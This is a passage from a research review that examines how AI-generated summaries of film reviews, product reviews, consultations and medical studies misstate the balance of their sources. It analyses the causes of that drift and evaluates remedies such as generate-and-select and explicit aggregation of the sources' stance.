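The term $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The constant $a$ is a lean towards one pole, so a positive $a$ makes every film sound better than it is. The slope $b$ shifts films that critics mostly liked and films they mostly disliked in opposite directions. If $b$ is −0.5, a film that 90% of critics liked comes across as one that 70% liked, and a film that 10% liked as one that 30% liked, which is drift towards neutral. If $b$ is +0.5, a film that 70% liked comes across as one that 80% liked, which is drift towards the majority. These two drifts have opposite effects on the overall verdict, but either can leave the average error at zero.

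Drift that is too small to detect in one summary can be clear across many. Suppose a system's summaries typically miss by 15 points. Over 900 films, random errors of that size would average out to about half a point, so a consistent drift of 2 points in one direction would stand out.

Fairness researchers make the same distinction. Equal Coverage measures how unevenly a single summary covers positive, neutral and negative reviews, while Coverage Parity measures the unevenness that remains after averaging over many summaries. Li and colleagues calculated both for 50-word summaries that three small models wrote from sets of eight Amazon reviews. The average imbalance in one summary was about 8 percentage points, and 1.9 to 2.8 points remained after averaging. Purely random imbalances would have shrunk to roughly $8/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.5 points, over the 300 products in a test set. Most, but not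 all, of the unfairness was therefore random. Coverage Parity uses absolute values, so these scores don't show which reviews the models favoured.

### Towards the majority

Drift towards the majority matters in public consultations, where officials may read a summary instead of hundreds of comments. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a generated summary on criteria including how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

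To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They defined minorities in two ways:

| Who counts as a minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose answers were unusual, according to software | 0.03 | 0.04 |

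The gap is how much better the summaries represented everyone else than the software's minority, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score. Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the minority had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's small size alone doesn't explain the result.

But neither definition captures the minority that matters most for an overall verdict, such as the 30% who oppose a policy that 70% support. One person who felt in the minority had written that more data on tariffs was needed, as had many others. The software compared answers only with others that shared their stance or topic, so it picked out unusual reasons and experiences, such as using AI to help ferment kombucha. A good summary of 1,000 answers has to leave out details like that. The study shows that summaries cover rare content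 less well, but not that they exaggerate the size of the majority.

DeYoung and colleagues' experiments with film reviews come closer to testing whether summaries exaggerate the majority opinion, and the results are mixed. When the balance of positive and negative reviews changed, the sentiment of most systems' summaries changed too little, which is the opposite of exaggeration. But the summaries' sentiment also tended to be either low or high, so a film with a narrow majority could still get a one-sided summary.

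A system that favours frequent content could drift away from the opinion of real buyers, because that content may not come from most customers. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries overrepresent fake reviews. Fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do, so they create common themes, which the summaries prioritize.

### Towards neutral or towards praise

The summaries that changed an Amazon review's sentiment label did so in different directions, which Alessa and colleagues break down for both Amazon reviews and news interviews. In the table, "in" is the percentage of texts that became neutral when summarized, and "out" is the percentage that stopped being neutral. The net change is the change in total score per 100 texts, counting a positive text as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1.

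| Model | Amazon: in | Out | Net | News interviews: in | Out | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.3 | 3.1 | +1.0 | 13.1 | 11.5 | +3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5 | 2.9 | −0.8 | 11.2 | 10.6 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9 | 2.4 | +1.9 | 12.2 | 9.7 | +1.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 28.1 | 2.4 | −12.7 | 15.5 | 9.9 | +7.2 |

On Amazon reviews, the first three models changed texts to neutral three to four times as often as they changed neutral texts to positive or negative. Average sentiment hardly changed, because they toned down both praise and complaints. Only Phi-3-mini's summaries were noticeably less positive overall than the reviews, mostly because it turned positive reviews into neutral summaries. On news interviews, the first two models made about as many changes in one direction as in the other, which is what random error would produce.

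The Amazon pattern may be partly random too. If most reviews are positive and few are neutral, a classifier that occasionally confuses neighbouring labels will produce many changes from positive to neutral and few from neutral to positive. The models were also small or old. A neutral summary would be wrong for one glowing review but may be right for ten conflicting ones. Each summary in this experiment condensed a single text, so it didn't test whether models can identify when a neutral summary is right.

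There is some evidence that summaries from newer products drift toward neutral. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that the summaries also reduce negative affect. A calmer version of an angry article conveys the article's stance less faithfully, though readers may well prefer it.

The best-known evidence for drift towards praise comes from Tripadvisor, where Quan and Shen found that AI summaries of hotels scored higher than the guest reviews. Part of this gap could arise even if the summaries were faithful, because of how VADER, the sentiment tool they used, scores texts. Suppose a hotel has three reviews, two whose positive and negative words add up to +6 and one whose words add up to −6. Their VADER scores are 0.84, 0.84 and −0.84, which average 0.28. A summary that quoted all three in full would total +6 and score 0.84,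 well above the reviews' average.

This effect is largest when reviews are mixed and disappears when they all agree. Quan and Shen's gap followed a similar pattern, peaking for hotels with around 2.5 to 3 stars and falling towards zero at five stars. They also found a larger gap for hotels with few reviews, which VADER's scoring doesn't obviously explain, so there may be real drift as well. Researchers could test this by having people read the summaries and guess each hotel's rating.

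In *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (2026), a response to the study, David Holtz of Columbia Business School also asks whether the result holds for other measures of sentiment. Holtz adds that evidence from one website with one summarizer can't establish that AI systems always amplify praise.

### Towards stronger claims

A summary can get the direction of a finding right and still state it too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they condensed. They looked for three changes:

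- from a specific group to a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- from the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain";
- from a finding to a recommendation, such as "doctors should offer the drug".

Only 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained this kind of broader conclusion, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. Explicitly asking it to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B showed the strongest tendency among the newer models, with increases of 26 to 73 percentage points over the originals, depending on the model and prompt. For the Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points and was not significant for any of them.

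Summaries written by human experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which condenses medical research for doctors, were not significantly broader than the original articles. When models summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. This comparison covered GPT-4 models and DeepSeek but no Claude model, so the result can't be generalized to all language models.

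The definition is also strict: a change of tense is enough to count, though many readers would take "reduced" and "reduces" to mean much the same in a summary of a trial. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements can be justified and useful, but they treat any broadening as an error because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text claims. The summaries do drift by that standard, but it doesn't follow that 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries would mislead a doctor.

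Some medical texts overstate their findings before any model summarizes them. Researchers use the term "spin" for wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had no significant effect on the main outcomes. Each abstract had a spun version and one that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. One spun abstract concluded that a treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the neutral version said it was "not more effective". Both versions reported the same numbers for the main outcome.

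Yun and colleagues asked 22 language models how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised every model's answers by more than 0.71 points, the increase it had produced among human experts in an earlier study. Models that were good at detecting spin when asked to look for it were still susceptible.

The models' plain-language summaries also kept the spin. Three models rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and rated them 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the abstract was spun. The gap was about as large for the original abstracts, so the summaries seem to have passed on the spin without adding to it. No people rated the summaries, and the size of the gap depended mainly on which model did the rating. Since the raters were susceptible to spin themselves, these figures probably overstate how much the summaries would sway an expert.

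A summary that repeats an abstract's spin is arguably faithful to the author's conclusion, but the same abstract contains the results that contradict it. The problem gets worse when a summary covers several trials. Averaging ten abstracts reduces random errors, but if all ten exaggerate in favour of the treatment, the average does too.

Older systems seem to have drifted the other way, towards reporting no effect. DeYoung and colleagues describe the output of their fine-tuned systems on clinical trials as "biased towards no effect". Those systems were trained on Cochrane summaries, and only 32% of the reviews in the training data had a significant effect, so "no effect" was usually a safe guess. RobotReviewer also tended to miss reported effects, which would add to this bias. Models that hadn't been trained on Cochrane's prose leaned towards reporting an effect. GPT-3 mostly reported a benefit,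 and GPT-4's summaries appeared to report effects far more often than the reviewers' did.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate direction from confidence. "The drug works" and "the drug doesn't work" point in opposite directions, but both are more confident claims than "the trials were too small to tell". The models' tendency to avoid answering "uncertain" in MedEvidence fits a drift towards confidence in either direction.

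### Towards false agreement, or false balance

A summary can also hide disagreement among its sources. Liu and colleagues gave three models web pages that contradicted each other on questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They asked for a three-paragraph report on each subject and used ConflictScore to check each claim in the report against each page. For GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B, between 51% and 54% of claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by at least one other.

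Telling the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered these figures by less than 2 percentage points. More detailed instructions did no better, and the share for Qwen3-32B rose to 56%.

The second ConflictScore measure, the proportion of opposing pages, suggests that the reports mostly agreed with the majority of pages that took a position on contested claims. It averaged about 0.15 over all claims for the two GPT models. Even if the contested claims accounted for all of this opposition, only about 28% of the pages that supported or opposed those claims would have opposed them. The method's generous definition of support may exaggerate the reports' agreement with the majority.

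A report can score high even when it presents disagreement openly. For example, "Some designers like infinite scrolling, while others find it frustrating" is balanced, but if the software splits it into two claims, pages may contradict each one, and both then count as contested. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed instructions, which told models to attribute each view to its source, didn't improve the scores.

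The prompt made a much larger difference in Aghaebe and colleagues' film experiment. On their 10-point score for how explicitly a summary conveys disagreement between critics, Qwen3-14B averaged 6.36 when it fused all the reviews directly, but only 2.66 when it first answered questions about them and then summarized the answers. Answering questions first may lead the model to settle on a single answer to each, which would remove the dissent before it writes the summary. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.18 with direct fusion, but many of its summaries were incomplete or unreliable, so a tendency to understate disagreement does not fully explain its low score.

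Summaries also err in the opposite direction. In an experiment with 144 people and simulated political discussions, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) found that AI summaries made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were. A summary that gives each side one sentence can have this effect even if every sentence is accurate.

### Do readers follow the summary?

Drift would matter less if readers ignored summaries or corrected for their errors. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 278 Americans and four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants saw the seller's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews in either order, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers rewrote real Amazon summaries to reverse their verdict, so the positive and negative versions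 covered the same features.

The table shows the fitted model's estimates of how far a summary moved attitudes in its own direction among people with an average prior rating.

| | Summary before the reviews | Summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Adding the two effects gives an estimate of how far a wrong verdict could shift a reader's opinion. Someone who reads a positive summary when a negative one would have been accurate ends up about 1.8 points too favourable if the summary comes before the reviews, and 0.8 points if it comes after them. Positive summaries may have had less effect than negative ones because the seller's description had already made a good impression, leaving less room for improvement.

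Reading the reviews helps, because people sided more with the reviews when the summary disagreed with them. Disagreement roughly doubled the reviews' influence, from about 0.6 to 1.3 points, and barely changed the summaries' influence. But participants rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summaries had influenced them more, so they may not have known when they needed to check.

These summaries had reversed verdicts, and nobody spent any money. The experiment shows that readers respond to a summary's verdict, but we can't use it to estimate how much they would respond to a drift of a few points.

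A smaller experiment has the same limitation. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary instead of the original review. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* gives the figures as 84% for the summary and 52% for the review, a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%. But the study had only 70 participants, and MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers looked for extreme cases, such as clearly negative reviews that had become positive. The result therefore shows the effect of badly distorted summaries and shouldn't be read as the effect of a typical one.

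In the experiment by Govers and colleagues on summaries of political discussions, the false impression of balance made people less likely to change their minds. Showing the accurate percentage of commenters who agreed increased conformity to the majority view beyond the effect of reading the comments.

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries in Social Media Improve Dialogue but Reduce Engagement*, found in two experiments that users' comments became more similar to the AI summaries they saw. If a platform later summarized those comments, the new summary could be based partly on text that already reflected drift in the first.

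### Which drifts recur?

The most widespread drift is the loss of rare views and qualifications. It appears in summaries of public consultations by all the models tested, in scientific summaries by most models, and in reports on disputed questions. Some of this loss is unavoidable in a short text, but it becomes an error when a summary drops the opposition to a policy or the "may" in a medical finding, because that changes the overall conclusion.

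Positive and negative verdicts show no comparable pattern. Summaries of single Amazon reviews moved towards neutral, Tripadvisor's may lean towards praise, and summaries of clinical trials leaned towards "no effect" or "effect" depending on the system. Even the tendency to make stronger claims was weak or absent in Claude models, and a prompt that demanded accuracy made it worse in ChatGPT-4o. A correction that works for one system could therefore make another's bias worse. Making Tripadvisor's summaries more critical would help if they really are too positive, but the same change would make Phi-3-mini's Amazon summaries even less faithful.

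## Why do models misjudge the balance of their sources?

No single cause is likely to explain drifts that differ so much between systems. A model may miscount the reviews. Its training may have rewarded text that sounds like a verdict more than it rewarded the right verdict. It may draw on a film's reputation as well as its reviews, or express the right balance in words that readers interpret differently. These explanations can all be true at once, but each makes a different prediction:

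| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Miscounting | Errors grow with the number of sources, even if the film is invented |
| Training by imitation | Summaries improve if training also rewards the right verdict |
| Prior knowledge | Errors are largest when the reviews contradict the film's reputation |
| Vague wording | The model gives the right percentage when asked, but its summary suggests another |

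### Counting

To convey that 30% of critics liked a film, a model has to classify each review as positive or negative and tally the results. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this over long inputs, and the researchers have since tested newer models on the benchmark. For its synthetic half, they took ten collections of short texts with known labels, including spam messages, news headlines and film reviews. They filled each input to a chosen length with texts from one collection, gave each text a date and a user ID, and left out the labels. The model must answer questions such as which label is most common or how many texts have a particular label. The proportions of the labels are random, so a model can't rely on knowing that most text messages aren't spam.

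Numerical answers get partial credit:

$$\text{score} = 0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$$

Here $y$ is the correct number and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. An answer off by 1 scores 0.75, and one off by 5 scores 0.24. Other types of answer have to match exactly. The table shows average scores, in percent, for inputs of three lengths.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
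| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Of the 15 models with a score at 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 50%.

These scores make models look worse at judging a balance than they are. About 330 of the film reviews fit into 128,000 tokens. If 165 are positive and a model answers 170, it scores 0.24, even though its estimate of the positive share is off by just 1.5 percentage points. The same percentage error also lowers the score more as the input gets longer, so part of the decline comes from the scoring.

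Some models also lost points because they didn't answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit on reasoning in 64% of cases. A summarizer's failure to count would be harder to notice, because the model can still write a fluent paragraph.

To find out which step causes the errors, Bertsch and colleagues added the correct label to every text, so the models only had to find the relevant texts and add them up. This raised the scores of four models by between 0.79 and 10.9 points. If labelling errors were accumulating, the labels should have helped more with longer inputs, but they didn't consistently. They also didn't help the small GPT-5-nano more than GPT-5. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is finding and aggregating the texts rather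 than labelling them.

The conclusion is convincing for this benchmark, but the benchmark was deliberately made easy to label. It excludes texts that two other models both misclassified, and it reduces finer sentiment scales to clear positive and clear negative. Ordinary reviews are harder to classify. In *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B classified the sentiment of film texts correctly 84% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 88%.

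Random labelling errors of that size can systematically bias the overall result towards neutral, even if the model tallies its labels perfectly. Suppose a model mislabels 12% of positive reviews and 12% of negative ones. A film that 90% of critics liked will seem to have 80% positive reviews, and one that 10% liked will seem to have 20%. More reviews wouldn't help, because the errors cancel out only when opinion is evenly divided.

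### Finding facts and combining them

Several benchmarks show that models can find single facts in inputs too long for them to aggregate reliably. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on OOLONG's synthetic questions and on RULER, an older benchmark that mostly tests finding facts hidden in long texts.

Two other studies use invented business documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) generates documents from a database of fictional people, leases and sales. Some questions need only one document, such as what the rent is in a particular lease, while others require combining many, such as how many leases a landlord has. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) repeats the method with 35 models. In the table, the results for Qwen3 Next come from the first study and those for Qwen3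 Coder from the second.

| Model | Input length (tokens) | Finding facts | Combining facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10,000 to 320,000 | 95% to 95% | 72% to 48% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 32,000 to 200,000 | 91% to 89% | 93% to 60% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 32,000 to 200,000 | 93% to 82% | 93% to 61% |

With shorter inputs, the two Qwen models combined facts about as well as they found them, and a gap opened only as the number of documents grew. GPT-5.4's OOLONG scores fell at four of the five steps from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens, but these scores are less certain because Sandlund asked only 30 questions at each length, which gives margins of error of up to 18 points. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) also found that GPT-5's performance dropped with longer inputs and more complex tasks.

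Part of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of many items at once. Sandlund trained a model much smaller than GPT-5.4 to divide a document among copies of itself, each handling at most 8,000 tokens. On documents of 80,000 tokens or more from the OOLONG benchmark, the model did roughly as well as GPT-5.4.

Statements about a majority also require a more thorough search than statements about individuals. A model can confirm that one critic disliked a film by finding one review, but "most critics disliked it" depends on all the reviews. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, isolated this difference by hiding a single matching sequence in a long list of random words and asking models for either any match or all matches. The correct answer was the same because there was only one match, but most models were much less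 accurate when asked for all matches. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and did better.

This may apply less to film reviews, because the reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' experiment total only about 820 tokens per film, a tenth of the shortest input in the OOLONG table. GPT-5.1 also estimated the balance of 50 YouTube comments well in Guo and colleagues' study. But counting can also fail at this scale. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), a model's accuracy at counting events in a log fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53.

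Miscounting is therefore a well-supported explanation when a model summarizes hundreds of sources, but a weaker one when a leading model summarizes a few dozen. GPT-5.4 seems to be the newest leading model with a published OOLONG score, so current models may handle longer inputs.

For clinical trials, even a perfect tally isn't enough, because the overall result depends on a weighted average of the effects.

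### Training by imitation

Most of the systems that DeYoung and colleagues tested learned by imitating human summaries. The usual form of this training adjusts the model to maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Here $x$ is the set of sources, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the human summary, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to that token. No term measures whether the summary matches the sources' overall stance, so the summary's verdict affects the training objective only through the tokens that express it.

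Suppose a 32-token summary has a single token that reveals whether critics liked the film. If the model raises its probability for that token from 0.5 to 0.9, the sum of the log-probabilities increases by 0.59. If it raises its probability for each of the other 31 tokens from 0.30 to 0.31, the sum increases by 1.02. A slight improvement in style therefore increases the sum more than a large improvement in predicting the verdict.

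The formula also gives the model the human writer's earlier words. After "Despite a charming lead, this comedy", the model can easily predict a complaint without the reviews. When it writes its own summary, it has to choose the opening itself. If it happens to begin with "Despite a charming lead", it will probably continue with a complaint even if most critics were pleased. This may be one reason the summaries' sentiment tended to jump between low and high instead of changing gradually with the reviews.

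Models could still learn the right verdict by imitation in principle, because the Rotten Tomatoes staff's summaries track the Tomatometer fairly well and a model that predicted them perfectly would too. But imitation gives them only a weak incentive to get the verdict right, and the training data had few examples (7,251 films and 1,675 medical reviews). Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards complete outputs, isn't enough by itself, presumably because the reward has to include the verdict. The version of REFLECT trained with reinforcement learning had an R-squared of 0.225 with the Tomatometer, compared with 0.430 for the version trained by imitation.

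Models' alternative outputs often include a summary with a more accurate verdict than the one a system would normally return. Something similar happens with tallies. In *TrajLong* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 78% on OOLONG's synthetic questions over three attempts, but scored 91% when only the best attempt counted. The gap fits the idea that models can produce the right answer without reliably selecting it, but it is weak evidence because the best of several attempts will beat the average even if they differ only by luck.

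The training explanation is plausible but largely untested. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a summarizer the same way, except that only one is rewarded for the right verdict. The explanation also applies less directly to GPT-4 and its successors, which weren't trained on the Rotten Tomatoes summaries in this experiment and whose developers also train them on ratings of whole answers. Those ratings could have a similar weakness, since a rater can judge style quickly but has to read all the reviews to check the balance.

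### What the model already knows

GPT-4's prompt gave the title of each film, so its summaries could reflect the film's reputation as well as the reviews. A simple model shows what this would do. Let $r$ be the share of positive reviews that a film is known for, $z$ the share in the reviews provided, and $w$ the weight on reputation. The summary's stance is then

$$g(\hat{y}) = w\,r + (1-w)\,z$$

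With the original reviews, $r$ and $z$ are equal, so the summary matches the Tomatometer whatever $w$ is. If we delete all the favourable reviews of a film that half of critics liked, the correct stance is 0, but the summary's stance will be 0.25 if $w$ is 0.5.

GPT-4's large fall in the deletion test fits this pattern. A general tendency to respond too weakly to the reviews wouldn't explain the fall, because GPT-4 would then have done badly on the original sets too. If every film started at 50% and measurement errors stayed the same, giving reputation a weight of about one half would produce a fall of this size.

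That calculation shows only that the explanation fits. DeYoung and colleagues write that they "can only speculate" about the cause, and suggest either that GPT-4 had memorized the original summaries or that removing strongly worded reviews made the task harder. A harder task should have hurt the other systems too, but half of them improved. But GPT-4 also differed from those systems in its prompt, its training and the length of its summaries, and any of these could matter. GPT-4 probably wasn't reproducing the original summaries, because its wording had little in common with theirs, but it could still have memorized that a film was a flop.

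Invented films would be a better test. Researchers could decide what share of the reviews should be positive, assemble real reviews to match, and replace the title and all the names. Roig's method goes further and generates the documents from templates, so no model can have seen the answers. If GPT-4's lead over the other systems disappeared for invented films, that would be strong evidence that it had relied on the real films' reputations.

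Recent films are an easier alternative, and Guo and colleagues used them for this reason. These films have weaknesses too, because a sequel inherits some of the reputation of the earlier films, and a model with web access can look up how a film was received.

A third design would directly measure how much weight a model gives a film's reputation. Researchers could give the model the same disguised reviews twice, once under the title of a film that 95% of critics liked and once under *Gigli*, which 6% liked. Any consistent difference between the summaries must then come from the title. If their sentiment differed by 0.30, the weight on reputation would be about 0.34, which is 0.30 divided by the 0.89 difference in approval between the films.

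Withholding the sources can also show how much models answer from memory. The other half of OOLONG uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, and fans publish detailed statistics about it online. When Bertsch and colleagues withheld the transcripts, the best of three models answered only 3.3 of 100 questions correctly on average, so memory can't explain much of the models' performance on that task. Film reception is much easier to remember than the number of dice rolls in an episode, so models might do much better without the sources on Rotten Tomatoes.

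Prior knowledge can't explain every failure. Roig's documents were entirely invented, and the models still struggled to combine them.

### Words for proportions

A model that judges the balance correctly can still convey it imprecisely, because "most critics liked it" is true whether 55% or 95% of them did. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023) asked 25 people which percentages words like "most" describe. They gave wider ranges for "few", "some" and "most" than for "no" and "all". The ranges for "few" and "most" hardly overlapped, so readers should rarely mistake a film that few critics liked for one that most liked, but they may well misjudge what share of critics liked it.

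Using a few broad phrases to describe sentiment would explain only a small part of the models' error. If a writer has five phrases, each covering a fifth of the scale from 0 to 100%, and readers always assume the middle of the range, the typical error is about 6 points. Summaries by Flan-T5-XL typically missed the Tomatometer by 17 points, and those by GPT-4 missed it by 12. If the error from broad phrases is independent of other errors, their squares add, so broad phrases would account for only about 12% of Flan-T5-XL's squared error and 23% of GPT-4's.

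A summary misleads readers more if they interpret a phrase differently from how the model used it. If a model writes "most" for 55% and the reader assumes 80%, the reader is 25 points off even though the model counted correctly. Models differ from people, and from one another, in how they use these words. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), o4-mini ordered "a few", "some", "many" and "most" the same way people generally did, but GLM-4.6V rarely used "many" and often chose "some" where "many" would have fitted. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models understood words like "most" less well than smaller ones, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

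None of these experiments used summaries of reviews, so it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that vague wording plays a role there. To test it, researchers could give a model the same reviews twice, asking first for a percentage and then for a summary. If the percentage is right but readers of the summary infer a different one, the error seems to lie in the wording. But asking for a percentage may prompt the model to count reviews that it wouldn't otherwise have counted. To distinguish poor wording from a failure to count, researchers could add a third condition in which the model gets the correct percentage and only has to put it into words.

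## What makes summaries reflect their sources better?

Because a system's unused drafts often include one with a better verdict, the simplest remedy is to write several and pick one.

### Generate and select

DeYoung and colleagues tested this on films in three steps:

1. The system writes five drafts, with a penalty on drafts that resemble one another. For GPT-4, the team sampled five responses to the same prompt instead.
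2. A classifier trained on IMDB film reviews labels each source review as positive or negative. The share of positive labels is the estimated target.
3. The BERT model that measures sentiment scores each draft, and the system returns the one closest to the target.

For *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 0.37. The five drafts, in paraphrase, scored as follows:

| Draft | Sentiment | Distance from target |
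|---|---|---|
| A few laughs almost make up for the uneven tone and stale jokes | 0.243 | 0.127 |
| A few laughs almost make up for the aimless, crass script | 0.288 | 0.082 |
| It has its moments, but the jokes are crass and crude | 0.434 | 0.064 |
| It has some crotch thrusts, but too few of them land | 0.429 | 0.059 |
| It has its moments, but the jokes are crass and crude. The script | 0.406 | 0.036 |

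The method compares drafts only by sentiment, so it can choose an unfinished one. Here it picks the last draft, which breaks off mid-sentence but is otherwise practically the same as the third. The fragment lowered the score by about 3 points, which was enough to decide the choice, although it is far less than the BERT model's typical error of 15.

The method still raised the correlation with the Tomatometer for every system tested. The table shows R-squared for two of them.

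| Method | PRIMERA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Best of five ordinary drafts, estimated target | 0.685 | |
| Best of five varied drafts, estimated target | 0.749 | 0.814 |
| Best of five varied drafts, true Tomatometer | 0.890 | 0.914 |

PRIMERA's improvement from 0.608 to 0.749 reduces its typical error from about 17 points on the Tomatometer to 14. GPT-4 improved with the true target but hardly at all with the estimated one, so its drafts included better summaries that the estimate was probably too inaccurate to identify. Using the true target can be legitimate, since Rotten Tomatoes already has the Tomatometer score and a shop has its customers' star ratings.

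These gains are partly circular because the same BERT model selects the drafts and scores the result. Suppose all five drafts convey the right sentiment, but the model's readings are typically off by 10 points, independently for each draft. Picking the draft whose reading is closest to the right sentiment would cut the typical measured error to about 3 points, even though all five are equally accurate. The selected PRIMERA summaries also correlated better with the Tomatometer than the Rotten Tomatoes staff's summaries did (0.880 against 0.836), but the model had only one staff summary per film to score.

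Human judgement provides some independent support. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged which summary better matched the reference's sentiment, and significantly preferred the selected ones (p = 0.003). However, the pairs came from the fifth of cases in which the two summaries' measured sentiment differed most, so the result shows only that people notice large differences and does not establish that the typical summary improved.

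### Declining to summarize

If none of the drafts has the right verdict, a system can abstain, or return nothing. DeYoung and colleagues tried this on clinical trials. RobotReviewer classified each trial report as showing an effect or none, and the majority classification became the target verdict. The system then returned its most probable draft that matched the target, or abstained if none did.

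Flan-T5-Base's macro-F1 rose from 0.538 to 0.660, but it abstained on 36% of the reviews. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Flan-T5-Base on 360 reviews | Normal output | Generate and select |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the meta-analysis | 246 | 167 |
| Verdict doesn't match | 114 | 64 |
| No summary | 0 | 129 |

The method removed 50 wrong verdicts but also 79 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong summary does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. This may well be true in medicine, but the rise in macro-F1 doesn't show that the method removed more right verdicts than wrong ones.

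Selecting among drafts can't help much if they all give the same wrong answer. GPT-4 abstained on 45% of reviews, and its accuracy stayed at 64.0%. Even when the team used the true result of the meta-analysis as the target, GPT-4 abstained on 41% of reviews, because RobotReviewer didn't find the right verdict in any of GPT-4's five drafts.

The majority vote is a poor target for trials because it is a form of vote counting. If several inconclusive trials show a clear effect when pooled, the method will discard a correct draft in favour of a wrong one. If the reports include effect sizes, pooling them would give a better target.

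### Deciding the verdict before writing

Explicit aggregation means computing the sources' overall stance outside the text generator, which then only puts it into words. DeYoung and colleagues mention an early example from 2021, in which Shah and colleagues extracted findings about health and nutrition, used hand-written rules to combine them, and generated text from the result.

Aghaebe and colleagues use belief merging for this. A language model first extracts each critic's opinion on up to seven aspects of a film, including plot, performances and overall success. Software then compares all 128 combinations of positive and negative verdicts and picks the one with the smallest total distance from the critics' opinions. Finally, a language model turns each verdict into a sentence and condenses the sentences into a summary.

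In a small example with two aspects, critic A liked both the plot and the performances, critic B liked only the performances, and critic C liked neither. Each disagreement with a critic adds 1 to the distance.

| Possible verdict | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plot, good performances | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Good plot, bad performances | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bad plot, good performances | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
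| Bad plot, bad performances | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The third verdict wins, so the summary would say that the film has a bad plot but good performances.

The distances add up separately for each aspect. If critic $i$ gives an aspect a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1, the total distance is $\sum_i (1-c_i)$ for a positive verdict and $\sum_i c_i$ for a negative one. The positive verdict has the smaller total whenever the mean score is above 0.5, so belief merging, as used here, just rounds the average on each aspect to good or bad.

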